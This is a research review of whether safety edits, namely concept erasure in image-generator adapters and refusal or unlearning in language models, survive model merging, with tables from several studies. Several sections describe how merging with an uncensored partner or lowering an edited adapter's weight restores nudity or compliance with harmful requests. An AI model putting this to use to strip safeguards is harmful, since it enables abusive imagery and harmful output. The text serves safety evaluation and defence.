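*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure might work. It may make the model less likely to generate the concept, or it may only interfere with the internal guidance that steers the model towards it. LoRAShield looks like the second, since it changes how the generator responds to certain words. If so, a partner adapter would only need to give the model another way to generate nude figures, without teaching it to draw them.

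Other words in the prompt might provide a way around the edit. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, a method for erasing many concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, showed that the text encoder spreads information about a word across the rest of the prompt. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. An edit that changes the response to "nude" and its synonyms could leave similar traces in the other words, and a partner adapter that changes the response to many words at once could strengthen them. Nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of bypass for LoRAShield.

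Tests with hostile prompts are a common way to measure how robust an erasure is. Chen and colleagues ran several and found much lower nudity scores after editing, and *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring* is a recent paper that also uses them. But these tests don't show whether an edited adapter stays safe when combined with others, because they leave the weights unchanged.

In *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), erasure methods trained for robustness generally resisted attempts to recover nudity better than the other methods, but they did much more damage to pictures that should have stayed the same.

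### Merging erasure adapters with each other

A developer who wants to erase many concepts can train a separate adapter for each and merge them. This is an easier case than adding an ordinary adapter, because all the merged adapters are safety edits, but it still shows how edits interact when they change the same weight matrices.

Lu, Wang and colleagues combined 100 adapters, each trained to remove a different celebrity from an image model. They first changed the base model's cross-attention so that neighbouring words no longer carried traces of each name. Then, for each celebrity, they generated eight pictures, marked the regions that showed the person, and trained an adapter to stop those regions from responding to the name. The simplest way to combine the adapters was a weighted sum with coefficients that add up to 1. With equal coefficients, each adapter would keep a hundredth of its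 strength.

The paper's measurements show the opposite of its claim that this kind of merging weakens the erasure, even though dilution on that scale ought to undo it. Lu, Wang and colleagues used a celebrity detector to check how often the model could still produce recognisable pictures of the 100 erased celebrities and of 100 others it was supposed to keep.

| Model | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
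|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.48% | 93.88% |
| Cross-attention change only | 67.79% | 85.05% |
| With adapters, weighted sum | 0.08% | 32.16% |
| With adapters, fitted merge | 18.70% | 61.78% |
| Fitted merge, adapters trained on later steps | 4.31% | 84.56% |

The weighted sum erased almost everyone it was meant to erase, along with most of the people it was meant to keep. A likely explanation is that the adapters have a good deal in common. Suppose that each edit consists of a shared part S, which makes celebrities in general harder to draw, and a part Uᵢ that concerns one person. The equal average of N edits is

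S + (1/N)(U₁ + U₂ + … + U_N)

The shared part survives in full, while each individual part nearly disappears, as in Zaman and colleagues' rule. This would make the model bad at depicting celebrities of every kind. The explanation is a conjecture, because Lu, Wang and colleagues did not measure S, and poor image quality may also stop a detector from recognising a face.

Ordinary adapters may overlap in a similar way. *Modular Customization of Diffusion Models via Blockwise-Parameterized Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) hypothesizes that merged adapters mix up people's identities because each adapter changes how the base model draws people in general instead of adding one new person. If so, an edited portrait adapter and a partner adapter trained on someone else's portraits would change much the same thing, and merging them could weaken the safety edit even if the partner's training images were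 harmless.

The fitted merge in the table avoids averaging. It looks for one matrix W* that minimises

Σᵢ ‖W*eᵢ − (W′ + ΔWᵢ)eᵢ‖² + λ‖W*p − Wp‖²

Here eᵢ stands for the words connected with concept i, p for ordinary words, W for the original matrix and W′ for the matrix after the cross-attention change. For each celebrity's name, W* should give the same result as that celebrity's own adapter, and for ordinary words it should give the same result as W. The problem has an exact solution, so it needs no further training. Most of the remaining improvement came from training each adapter mainly on the later steps of image generation, when a vague face becomes a particular person, so that erasing Bill Clinton does less harm to images of Bill Murray. But the fitted merge accounts only for the adapters and words that the developer puts into it, so it gives no guarantee about an adapter that someone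 adds afterwards.

In *Z-Erase*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) merge their erasure adapters by equal averaging and warn that adding them at full strength removes too much or damages the model's general knowledge. The formula above suggests that this happens because a full sum contains N copies of the shared part. They attribute the success of averaging to the adapters' changes being nearly at right angles to each other, but they don't measure the angles, and their only evidence for the merged model is example pictures. Even if the changes were at right angles, averaging would still dilute each edit to 1/N of its strength, and the edit would have to work at that strength.

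Their method also raises a problem for ordinary partners. It applies to newer generators that process words and picture regions in a single sequence with the same matrices. Changing those matrices directly turned the pictures into noise, so Jiang and colleagues apply the erasure adapter only to the words:

- for words, the matrix is W + ΔW
- for picture regions, the matrix is still W

An ordinary adapter usually changes both the text side and the picture side of the model. Adding one at full strength would leave the edit in place on the text side, but there would be no edit on the picture side to counter the adapter's changes there. Jiang and colleagues list a separate training setting for models that people will use with other adapters, but its stated purpose is to keep the model easy to edit and able to take on new styles, not to preserve the erasure.

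*DYME* (Liu, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) avoids merging the adapters' weights. The system keeps one erasure adapter per concept and switches on only those relevant to the prompt. At each step of image generation, every active adapter makes its own prediction, and the system averages the predictions. To reduce interference, Liu and colleagues train the adapters to have unrelated effects. One constraint compares how two adapters change the output of cross-attention on training prompts. Another compares the adapters' weights directly, to cover prompts outside the training set.

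Each test prompt named two erased objects, such as a beaver and a dolphin, and the system failed if either one still appeared.

| How the two adapters were combined | Pictures still showing an erased object |
|---|---|
| Averaged predictions, both constraints | 2% |
| Averaged predictions, no constraint on weights | 8.5% |
| Averaged predictions, no constraint on effects | 34.5% |
| Averaged predictions, neither constraint | 40% |
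| Merged weights or alternating adapters, both constraints | 53.25% |

The last figure is the mean of the results from two methods. One merges the adapters' weights, and the other alternates between the adapters during generation, using one at a time. Liu and colleagues don't report the two results separately, but since neither rate can exceed 100%, each must be at least 6.5%. Merging the weights therefore failed at least three times as often as averaging the predictions, and perhaps far more often, even though training had pushed the adapters apart. The formula would predict this, because adapters with little in common leave little for an average to preserve.

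The constraint on weights has a weaker foundation than the paper claims. Write Mᵢ for the combined change that adapter i makes to the value and output matrices of cross-attention. According to Liu and colleagues' theorem, two adapters have effects at right angles for every input if

MᵢᵀMⱼ + MⱼᵀMᵢ = 0

The proof works if both adapters give the same attention pattern, meaning that each region of the picture responds to the same words to the same degree. If the patterns differ, the condition does not guarantee right angles. They will often differ, because each adapter also changes earlier layers that help determine the pattern. This may be one reason the constraint on measured effects accounted for most of the result in the experiment.

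Averaging predictions also dilutes each adapter's effect when many adapters are active. Liu and colleagues tested erasing all the characters belonging to a brand, up to 62 at once. An erased character still appeared in 6.5% of the pictures for the smallest brands, 24.5% for medium-sized brands and 51% for the largest. They point out that pictures of a whole brand are harder to generate in the first place, but averaging dozens of predictions also leaves very little of each adapter's contribution. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) raises a similar concern about using a single adapter for a broad concept, because one fixed change may average the different edits that different kinds of picture need.

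Keeping the adapters separate suits a company that runs the generator on its own computers and decides which adapters are active. It offers no protection once someone has downloaded the model, because the adapters do the erasing and the user can leave them out.

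## Do refusal and unlearning in language models survive merging?

A language model's refusals can survive a merge almost intact or disappear almost completely, and one team got both results from nearly the same experiment. Most of the evidence on refusal comes from merging full fine-tuned models. Studies that merge adapters mostly examine corrected facts or try to predict which changes will merge well.

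### One misaligned model in the mix

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic warning in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. They merged full models by several common methods and found that one misaligned model could compromise the safety of the merged model.

*Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as showing that merging models that are all safe can produce an unsafe one. The cited work's subtitle fits a weaker claim, that one unsafe model can make the merged model unsafe. The first claim is much stronger because a true average of safe models can be unsafe only if the behaviour score is nonlinear in the weights.

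Hammoud and colleagues' remedy treats safety as one more skill for the merge to preserve. They generate synthetic safety data, such as harmful requests paired with safe replies, and add it to the data used to choose the merge coefficients. Roy and colleagues write the safety part of this as a search for the coefficients α that minimise

L(θ₀ + Σ αₖ(θₖ − θ₀)) + λR(α)

Here L is the merged model's loss on the safety data, and R is a penalty that favours small changes. The search can lower a misaligned model's coefficient, but each coefficient scales everything that model has learned, so lowering it for a misaligned medical model also weakens the medical knowledge it contributes. The search only helps people who want a safe result, since anyone else can choose the coefficients by hand.

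### A merge in which refusal survived

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) got a more reassuring result in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They fully fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model, one to grade medical prompts on a four-point scale of harmfulness and the other to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two with equal weights, using four different methods.

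| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Tuned to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Tuned to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

SLERP interpolates between two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line. These models' weights were so close to parallel that SLERP was nearly the same as linear interpolation, so only three of the four methods were effectively distinct.

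An equal linear average of a model that refuses 88.0% of jailbreaks and one that refuses 0.8% refused 81.1%, well above the 44% or so expected if refusal changed in proportion to the weights. Evidently the weights could change a lot before refusal fell sharply, much as they could when Peng and colleagues blended Llama-2's chat and base versions.

The safety that survived merging was rather crude, though. The original chat model refused about 7% of harmless prompts, while the merged models refused between 19% and 27%. The merged models also lost most or all of their ability to grade harm, which a model needs to answer a nurse's question about dangerous doses but refuse a poisoner's. Jailbreak scores alone don't show whether a model is useful, because a model that refused everything would score 100%.

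The grading model is a poor stand-in for an uncensored model. It had learned to reply with a harm grade, which does not count as a refusal, so although it refused only 0.8% of jailbreaks, it may not have helped with the rest. Its perfect score on harmless prompts also doesn't mean that it answered them usefully. Among the merged models, the linear average scored 12.7% on grading, where guessing would give about 25% if the four grades were equally common. This suggests that it often gave no valid grade.

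### Why the size of an update can decide the outcome

Choudhary and colleagues first checked whether the two task vectors opposed each other. The vectors' cosine similarity was 0.011, so they were almost at right angles. The refusal update was much larger, with a length of 0.84 to 1.41 in each layer, compared with 0.20 to 0.35 for the grading update. Even at half strength, the refusal update was larger than the grading update at full strength.

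A linear average halves both updates whatever their size, but size can still affect the result. A large update may push a behaviour so far past its threshold that half the update is enough to produce it. A large update may also change the signals passing through each layer so much that a small, precise update no longer works as it did in training.

TIES favours the larger update more directly, because when two updates change a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the larger one. If refusal training raises a weight by 0.008 and grading training lowers it by 0.002, a linear average raises the weight by 0.003, while TIES discards the grading change and raises it by the full 0.008. TIES kept the refusal update in 73.5% of these conflicts.

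The difference in size probably came from the training data, since the refusal model was trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000. Choudhary and colleagues therefore retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. The table below, calculated from their scores, shows how much of each model's improvement over the original chat model remained after merging.

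| Merge | Refusal gain kept, 262,000 examples | Refusal gain kept, 9,000 examples | Grading gain kept, 262,000 examples | Grading gain kept, 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 88% | 62% | 16% | 13% |
| TIES | 90% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| DARE with TIES | 95% | 1% | 1% | 26% |

With the smaller refusal dataset, DARE with TIES removed almost all the effect of the refusal training, even though nobody had tuned the other model in the merge to be harmful. The merged model refused 29.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 28.7% for the original model. DARE drops entries at random, so another random draw might give a different figure.

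The second run only partly supports Choudhary and colleagues' claim that size plays a causal role. The retrained model also refused less often before merging, at 77.0% instead of 88.0%, so its refusals may have had less margin to lose. They report that the number of large weight changes fell about fortyfold, but this does not establish that the two updates ended up the same size. If size had been the main reason the model lost its grading ability, that ability should have recovered under the linear average or TIES, and it did not. They suggest rescaling the full-data updates to the same length before merging, which would be a better test.

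Refusal may also be easier to preserve than grading, because it requires one decision and familiar wording, while grading requires four distinctions and an exact format. Choudhary and colleagues looked for the attention heads (components that select which earlier words to use) that each model needed for its task. The grading model needed 76 of the 104 heads and the refusal model 63, of which 17 mattered only for refusal. After the full-data merge by DARE with TIES, only 5 of those 17 were still necessary, yet refusal remained at 85.3%. Every merge kept about half or more of the heads needed for grading, but grading still failed. A developer therefore cannot verify a merged model's safety just by checking that the relevant parts of the network are still in use.

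### How much safety a plain average loses

Roy and colleagues compared plain averaging with their own method, AlignMerge, on larger models. They again merged full models, combining an instruction-tuned model, a safety-trained one and one or more specialists. These are some of their results for Llama-3 8B, where a higher score from the judge means safer behaviour.

| Model | Toxicity rate | Judge's alignment score | Reasoning score |
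|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 18.4% | 7.4 | 73.5 |
| Safety-trained model | 6.1% | 8.3 | 69.2 |
| First specialist | 25.8% | 6.9 | 79.1 |
| Second specialist | 24.1% | 7.1 | 80.3 |
| Plain average | 22.7% | 7.0 | 78.4 |
| TIES | 17.6% | 7.6 | 78.2 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3% | 8.4 | 79.6 |

Plain averaging lost the whole benefit of the safety-trained model. The merged model was more toxic than the instruction-tuned one, although it kept most of the specialists' reasoning ability. If the four original models had equal weight, a linear relation would predict a toxicity rate of 18.6%, their mean. The merged model's rate was somewhat higher than that, but still lower than either specialist's. The unsafe models diluted the safe one, so this result doesn't support the claim that merging safe models produces an unsafe one.

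AlignMerge starts from the instruction-tuned model θ₀ and looks for the best change δ. In simplified form, it minimises

Σₖ wₖ‖δ − Δₖ‖² + λ‖Pδ‖² + μ max(0, a₀ − a(θ₀ + δ))²

The first term keeps the merged model close to the models being merged, where Δₖ is model k's change from θ₀. On its own, this term gives an ordinary weighted average. The second term penalises movement in the directions that most affect responses to safety prompts, which are given by P. The third penalises the merged model if its alignment score a falls below a target a₀. This score is AQI, which measures how cleanly the model's internal representations separate safe prompts from unsafe ones.

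AlignMerge optimises AQI, so a higher AQI is weak evidence that it works. The toxicity rate and the judge's score are better evidence. Across four other model families, the mean toxicity rate was 8.9% with AlignMerge and 23.4% with plain averaging.

However, one of their results is hard to reconcile with the formula, which caps the target at the instruction-tuned model's own AQI of 0.62. When they removed the third term, the merged model's AQI was 0.71. That is above the target, so the penalty would have been zero and restoring it should have changed nothing. Instead, AQI rose to 0.77 and the toxicity rate fell from 13.9% to 8.3%. Either they set a higher target than the formula allows or something else differed between the runs. Until that is explained, it's safer to rely on their figures for plain averaging than on their explanation of why AlignMerge does better.

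### Reporting the worst-preserved behaviour

A single average over all of a model's abilities would make the plain merge look fairly good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, recommend reporting the worst-preserved ability as well. They define retention as

(score after merging − base model's score) / (score before merging − base model's score)

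A value of 1 means that the merge kept all the gain from fine-tuning, 0 means that it kept none, and a negative value means that the merged model is worse than the base. In Roy and colleagues' figures for Llama-3 8B, taking the instruction-tuned model as the base, the plain average retained 72% of the second specialist's gain in reasoning, but its retention of the safety-trained model's gain in avoiding toxic output was −35%, so the mean of 19% is not representative of either result.

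Worst-case reporting has its own weaknesses. The ratio becomes unstable when fine-tuning made little difference, and the lowest of many noisy scores will look bad by chance. It also covers only the behaviours tested. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, a report on jailbreak refusal alone would have missed the increase in needless refusals of harmless prompts.

Tang and colleagues also propose MergeProbe, a tool for predicting how well adapters will merge. After the first 10% of an adapter's training, it compares the adapter's weight changes, gradients and effects on internal signals with those of other adapters. Depending on the predicted conflict, it recommends merging the adapters, changing their coefficients, removing the conflicting parts or keeping them separate. They report that directly averaging five adapters retains 58.3% of the safety adapter's gain, the lowest share among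 the five, and that MergeProbe raises this to 88.7%. But these figures come from a simulator and small pilot runs, so they don't measure how much refusal real adapters lose. Tang and colleagues say the figures illustrate the expected ordering of the methods.

### Which adapters merge well?

Results with real adapters are less clear-cut. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 1,931 multiple-choice questions about named people, places and things. For each of the 824 questions it got wrong, they trained a separate adapter on Wikipedia passages about the subject, and 639 of the adapters corrected the answer. The researchers then merged each adapter repeatedly with randomly chosen others and recorded how often the correction survived. This is the closest available test of how merging affects edits to a language model's knowledge, although none of the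 edits removes a fact.

Corrections survived best when the original model had almost chosen the right answer. This fits the idea of a threshold, because a correction that only has to move a close second into first place can lose much of its strength and still work. Safety edits often have to suppress output that the base model is very likely to produce. If the same pattern holds, the edits that suppress the strongest tendencies will be the most fragile. This is a conjecture, because Rahamim and colleagues did not test safety edits.

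The size of an adapter's update hardly predicted whether its correction survived, with a correlation of only about 0.1. In a second collection, in which each adapter had learned a whole task for Mistral-7B, the adapters that survived worst were the largest on average, with a mean update length of 1.15 compared with 0.57 to 0.73 for the other groups. Choudhary and colleagues found the reverse for refusal, but the comparison is loose because Rahamim and colleagues mostly used KNOTS, which expresses all the adapters in a common set of directions before merging them. Still, the results show that making a safety edit larger does not reliably protect it.

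They also conclude that whether an adapter survives a merge depends mainly on the adapter itself. Corrections that had survived every earlier merge also survived being merged with more fragile ones. Tang and colleagues argue instead that an adapter may merge well with one partner and badly with another. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) supports their view with real image models. Predictions based on 28 measures of how two models relate had correlations of 0.45 to 0.70 with the actual result, and the measures that mattered varied with the merging method.

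The disagreement may be due to which adapters were merged. There is little reason to expect an adapter that corrects a fact about one singer to interfere with one about a different singer's birthplace. An adapter trained to comply with harmful requests is more likely to interfere with refusal, so a safety edit's survival after merging with random adapters is weak evidence that it would survive merging with this kind.

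### Unlearned models

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data, such as a copyrighted book, without retraining the model from scratch. Nobody seems to have directly tested whether it survives merging by combining an unlearned language model with separately trained weights and checking whether the forgotten material comes back.

The nearest thing is a merge with the original model. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, tested models at points along the straight line

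θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθᵤ

where θ₀ is now the model before unlearning and θᵤ is the model afterwards. At t = 0.5 the result is an equal average of the two full models. The forgetting did not build up evenly along the line. Moving away from the original model first suppressed its memory of the exact text, while deeper forgetting came later.

Diluting the unlearning moves the model back along the line, so the deeper forgetting should disappear first. A partly diluted model might then be unable to recite a passage but able to answer questions about its content. A test that checks only for copied text would miss this.

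They also studied paths between pairs of unlearned models. When the two models differed only in the random seed used for unlearning, forgetting along the path was at most 3.0 points worse on average than in the worse of the two models. When only one model had received its training examples in a planned order, it was at most 8.8 points worse. This is some evidence for the earlier suspicion that models which suppress the same thing in different ways may not average safely. However, the paths included both straight lines and curves trained to avoid such deterioration, so the figures do not directly measure the risk of plain averaging.

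A path that looks smooth can still include a failure. For one unlearning method tested on news articles, scores for forgetting and retained knowledge barely changed along the path between the two models. But privacy leakage, a measure of whether an attacker could tell that an article had been in the training data, swung between −100 and +100.

Hu and colleagues blended chat and base models, but their results do not show whether unlearning survives merging. Qwen2.5-7B's score on hazardous knowledge stayed between 60% and 62% at every blending ratio. Chat training is not meant to erase such knowledge, so merging had little to restore.

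Other researchers use merging to carry out unlearning or editing. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) combines separate unlearning adapters for models that handle both images and text, and *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) combines two complementary models to balance forgetting against preserved knowledge. In *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing* (2025), merging slightly reduced the success of the edits but also reduced the damage to unrelated facts and fluency. The edits weakened in this last case even though the researchers, as in the other two, chose the models and merging method to suit their purpose. A stranger's adapter would not be chosen to preserve the edits.

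## How does the merge ratio trade harmful output against usefulness?

Whoever merges two models chooses the ratio, and the same pair can be safe at one ratio and unsafe at another. A safety edit would be best protected if every ratio that restored the harmful output also made the model useless for the misuser's purpose. Chen and colleagues argue that their edited image adapters have roughly this protection. But in a larger experiment on language models, one model's compliance with harmful requests more than doubled while its mathematics score did not change.

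### Turning down an edited adapter

Chen and colleagues loaded their edited 3D-rendering adapter on its own at coefficients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 and measured nudity in the generated images. The nudity score fluctuated slightly but stayed low from 0.4 upwards. They plot the results as a curve but don't state the values.

The protection must fail at some point as the merge coefficient falls, because the base model can still draw nude figures. Chen and colleagues argue that a misuser has little reason to set the coefficient that low, since doing so also weakens the style or face that the adapter adds. Without that style or face, the misuser gets only pictures that the base model could already produce.

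The argument relies on how the edited file stores its contents. In the earlier notation, the model's weights are

W₀ + α(ΔW + E)

where ΔW is the adapter's original change and E is the edit. The file contains only the sum ΔW + E. A misuser who never had the original adapter can't subtract one part from the other, so lowering α weakens both together.

Whether this protects the adapter's owner depends on whether the style or the edit fades first. If the style is still recognisable at 0.3 but the edit has stopped working, someone misusing the adapter has a range of usable settings. The sweep covered only one style adapter on one base model, the same favourable pair as in the merge test, so it is weak evidence about portraits. A rough likeness may be enough to humiliate a real person, even if it wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted a convincing picture.

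The sweep also roughly indicates how much averaging a LoRAShield edit can survive. Averaging the edited adapter equally with one unrelated adapter would give it a merge ratio of 0.5, within the range where nudity stayed low. In an equal average of three adapters its ratio would be 0.33, which lies between two tested settings, and in an equal average of five it would be 0.2. These estimates assume that the other adapters don't affect nudity themselves.

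A misuser can also leave the edited adapter at full strength and raise the coefficient of a partner adapter that works against the edit.

### Adding a partner that removes refusals

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) varied the partner's coefficient in this way. They took three chat models of 7 to 8 billion weights (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3) and merged each separately with two partners. One was a mathematics adapter they had trained themselves. The other was a public uncensored version of the same chat model, whose maker had altered the weights to remove the internal signal that leads to a refusal. Using four merging methods and five coefficients, they produced 120 merged models.

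Each merged model received 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. Two automatic judges classified every reply, and an attack counted as successful only if both classified the reply as harmful. Ma and colleagues labelled 100 replies by hand, and the results from this rule matched their labels 84% of the time.

The simplest of the four methods is a plain sum:

θ + λτ

Here θ denotes the weights of the safety-trained chat model, τ is the partner's task vector, and λ is the coefficient of τ. The table shows the attack success rates for this method.

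| Chat model | Partner | No partner | λ = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Uncensored | 19.5% | 26.8% | 32.5% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama | Uncensored | 17.0% | 18.2% | 24.7% | 30.7% | 38.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral | Uncensored | 48.3% | 50.7% | 57.8% | 59.0% | 62.7% | 65.2% |
| Qwen | Mathematics | 19.5% | 17.5% | 11.7% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 10.7% |
| Llama | Mathematics | 17.0% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
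| Mistral | Mathematics | 48.3% | 51.5% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

With the uncensored partner, each increase in the merge coefficient raised the rate of harmful output on all three models, but Qwen's test scores did not measurably fall. Qwen solved 80% of a set of school mathematics problems before the merge and at coefficients of 0.2 and 0.6. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge was 74% both before the merge and at 0.6. Someone who cared only about these abilities would have no reason to choose a low coefficient.

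With a single partner, the plain sum is also a weighted average, (1 − λ)θ + λθᵤ, where θ are the chat model's weights and θᵤ are the uncensored model's. When the coefficient λ is 1, the chat model drops out and the "merged" model is just the uncensored one. The measurements are consistent with this, since the merge at 1.0 complied with 60.3% of the requests and an uncensored Qwen model made by the same recipe complied with 61% on its own. Only the columns from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore show the effect of merging.

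In those columns, Qwen's rate rises almost in proportion to the coefficient. At 0.6 it was 46.0%, close to the 44.0% on a straight line from 19.5% to 60.3%. Llama's rate at 0.6 was 30.7%, below the 38.6% on its own line, and it then rose by 15 points in the last step. Neither model shows the wide safe range that Peng and colleagues found between Llama-2's chat and base versions. But a gradual curve doesn't rule out thresholds. If a model switches abruptly from refusing to complying on each request, but at a different coefficient for each, the share of the 400 requests it complies with will still rise smoothly.

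The same ratio can also have very different effects with different partners, so a website could not declare any ratio safe for every partner. Ma and colleagues merged Qwen with several other uncensored models at 0.6. A partner that complied with 68% of the requests on its own raised Qwen's rate to 62%, while one that complied with 63% raised it only to 47%. A third partner, whose maker had barely reduced its refusals, did not weaken Qwen's safety at all.

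All four merging methods gave rates within 3.5 points of each other, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the partner matters rather than the method. This is reasonable for merges with one partner, but it may not extend to merges with several. TIES, for example, differs from a plain sum mainly in how it resolves conflicts between task vectors, which can't arise when there is only one. If their linear method is the usual weighted average, it is algebraically the same as the plain sum here. The two still differed by 2.6 points on Qwen at 0.2, which gives a rough idea of the noise in the table.

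Ma and colleagues warn that the apparent safety gain from merging Qwen and Llama with a harmless partner, shown in the mathematics rows, is largely an artefact of the scoring. Some HarmBench requests ask for copyrighted text, and the judges often counted a reply as harmful even when it didn't reproduce the text. The two judges flagged 21% of the copyright replies from the unmerged models and the mathematics merges, but HarmBench's own check for copying flagged none of them. The mathematics partner seems mainly to have reduced these false alarms.

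The artefact can't explain all of the rise with the uncensored partner. Of the 50 requests that Ma and colleagues sampled at random for further tests, 13 (26%) concerned copyright. If the full set has a similar share, a model that went from failing none of these requests to failing all of them would gain about 26 points, but Qwen's rate rose by 41.

Mistral is the more worrying case for someone who merges adapters without meaning harm. It was poorly aligned before merging, and at a merge ratio of 0.6 the mathematics partner raised its rate of harmful output to 65.0%, compared with 59.0% for the uncensored partner. Ma and colleagues suggest that Mistral's safety training was so shallow that almost any merge would erode it. Harmless partners also made Qwen less safe, but the effect was much smaller. Its rate rose from about 20% to 24% with a programming partner and to 28% with one trained on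 general instructions.

Low scores on these fixed requests did not predict how well a merged model would resist more determined attempts to get past its refusals.

### When a trade-off exists

The two studies reach opposite conclusions about misusers because they varied the weights of different components in the merge. Chen and colleagues lowered the weight of the adapter that held both the safety edit and the desired style, while Ma and colleagues raised the weight of a partner that weakened refusals without affecting the chat model's skills.

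The linear approximation used earlier makes this more precise. Suppose that a change in the merge ratio shifts the weights by a small amount d. As before, g contains the rate at which the harm score rises with each weight. Let h be the same for a score of usefulness. Then

change in harm ≈ ⟨g, d⟩

change in usefulness ≈ ⟨h, d⟩

A misuser faces a trade-off only if the weight shift that increases harmful output also reduces usefulness. Turning down LoRAShield's adapter shifts the weights along −(ΔW + E), which removes part of the safety edit E but also part of the style ΔW. Adding the uncensored partner shifts them along τ. The partner's maker tried to remove refusals while changing as little else as possible. If they succeeded, ⟨h, τ⟩ is close to zero and the misuser faces little or no trade-off.

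This account needs refining because adding the uncensored model also lowers the chat model's weight in the average, to 40% at λ = 0.6. Because the uncensored model has the same mathematical ability as the chat model, the average keeps that ability in full, as Zaman and colleagues' rule would predict. Lowering a model's weight therefore makes the merge less useful only when no other model in it has the same skill.

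Chen and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for an adapter trained on one person's private photographs. Other adapters probably can't reproduce that person's face, so someone who dilutes the safety edit to misuse the adapter will also lose the likeness. The argument is weaker for a popular drawing style that many adapters can produce. It is weakest for a chat model's safety training, because uncensored versions of the model also have the skills people want from it.

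The argument also applies only to dilution, not to cases where the other adapter opposes or bypasses the edit while the edited adapter stays at full strength.

The trade-off also depends on whether the merge is a weighted average or a sum. In a weighted average, raising the partner's share lowers the edited adapter's, which weakens the edit but may also weaken the wanted skill. In a sum, the user can raise one coefficient without changing the other. If the edited adapter is the only source of the wanted skill, a sum with an opposing partner is the more serious test of the edit, because the user keeps the skill in full.

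Ma and colleagues measured usefulness only on abilities that the chat model already had. Someone who also wanted a new skill, such as expert medical knowledge, would need to merge the chat model with both a specialist model and an uncensored one. The extra task vectors might interfere with each other and reduce the new skill, as happened to harm grading in Choudhary and colleagues' merges. This was not tested in any of the 120 models.

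### Mixing a safety adapter into a task adapter

Developers can use the merge ratio for protection as well. Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, worked with Llama-2-7B-chat, a chat model from 2023. They trained a task adapter on 30 instructions addressed to an assistant that obeys absolutely, which made the model far more willing to comply with harmful requests. They trained a separate safety adapter on 10 to 30 harmful requests paired with refusals. Then they merged the two:

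W₀ + (1 − λ)ΔW_task + λΔW_safety

GPT-4 rated the replies to harmful requests from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate in the table is the share of replies that received a 5.

| Safety adapter's share, λ | Harmfulness rate | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.2% | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 44.0% | 3.12 |
| 0.2 | 40.0% | 2.97 |
| 0.3 | 32.9% | 2.64 |
| 0.4 | 2.0% | 1.14 |

Three quarters of the improvement came in the last step. Usefulness hardly changed. The model's summaries of 64 news articles scored 0.924 for similarity to reference summaries with the task adapter alone, 0.923 at a share of 0.3 and 0.928 at 0.4. General knowledge also held up at 0.4.

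At a merge ratio of 0.4, the model tended to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Gudipudi and colleagues therefore describe 0.3 as the more balanced choice. But at 0.3, about a third of the replies to harmful requests still received the worst possible rating, so that ratio would suit few public products.

The sudden drop between 0.3 and 0.4 may partly reflect how GPT-4 judged the replies. The task adapter had taught the model to open its replies with a stock promise to obey. Gudipudi and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 rated replies with this opening as harmful even when the rest of the reply was a refusal. If the opening disappeared between 0.3 and 0.4, the share of replies rated harmful would fall abruptly even if the model's compliance changed less.

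The experiment also can't show how much of the drop in harmful output came from the safety adapter. The shares sum to 1, so raising the safety adapter to 0.4 lowers the harmful task adapter to 0.6. Zhou and Rodolà found that mixing a misaligned adapter with an ordinary benign one in the same proportions left only about a tenth of its broad misalignment. Testing the task adapter alone at 0.6 would have separated the effect of shrinking it from the effect of adding the safety adapter, but Gudipudi and colleagues don't report such a test.

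An alternative setup kept the task adapter at full strength and added the safety adapter on top. In this setup, raising the safety coefficient made the model less useful, as measured by its general knowledge score, so the final method used adapter shares that sum to 1.

The table is less reassuring if a developer publishes the two adapters as separate files. A user can then lower the safety share from 0.4 to 0.3, or to 0, with no visible change in the summarisation score. Publishing only the merged adapter prevents this because the user can't separate the safety part from the task part, just as a misuser can't separate LoRAShield's edit from the adapter it protects. The user can still scale down the whole merged adapter, but doing so weakens the task part too.

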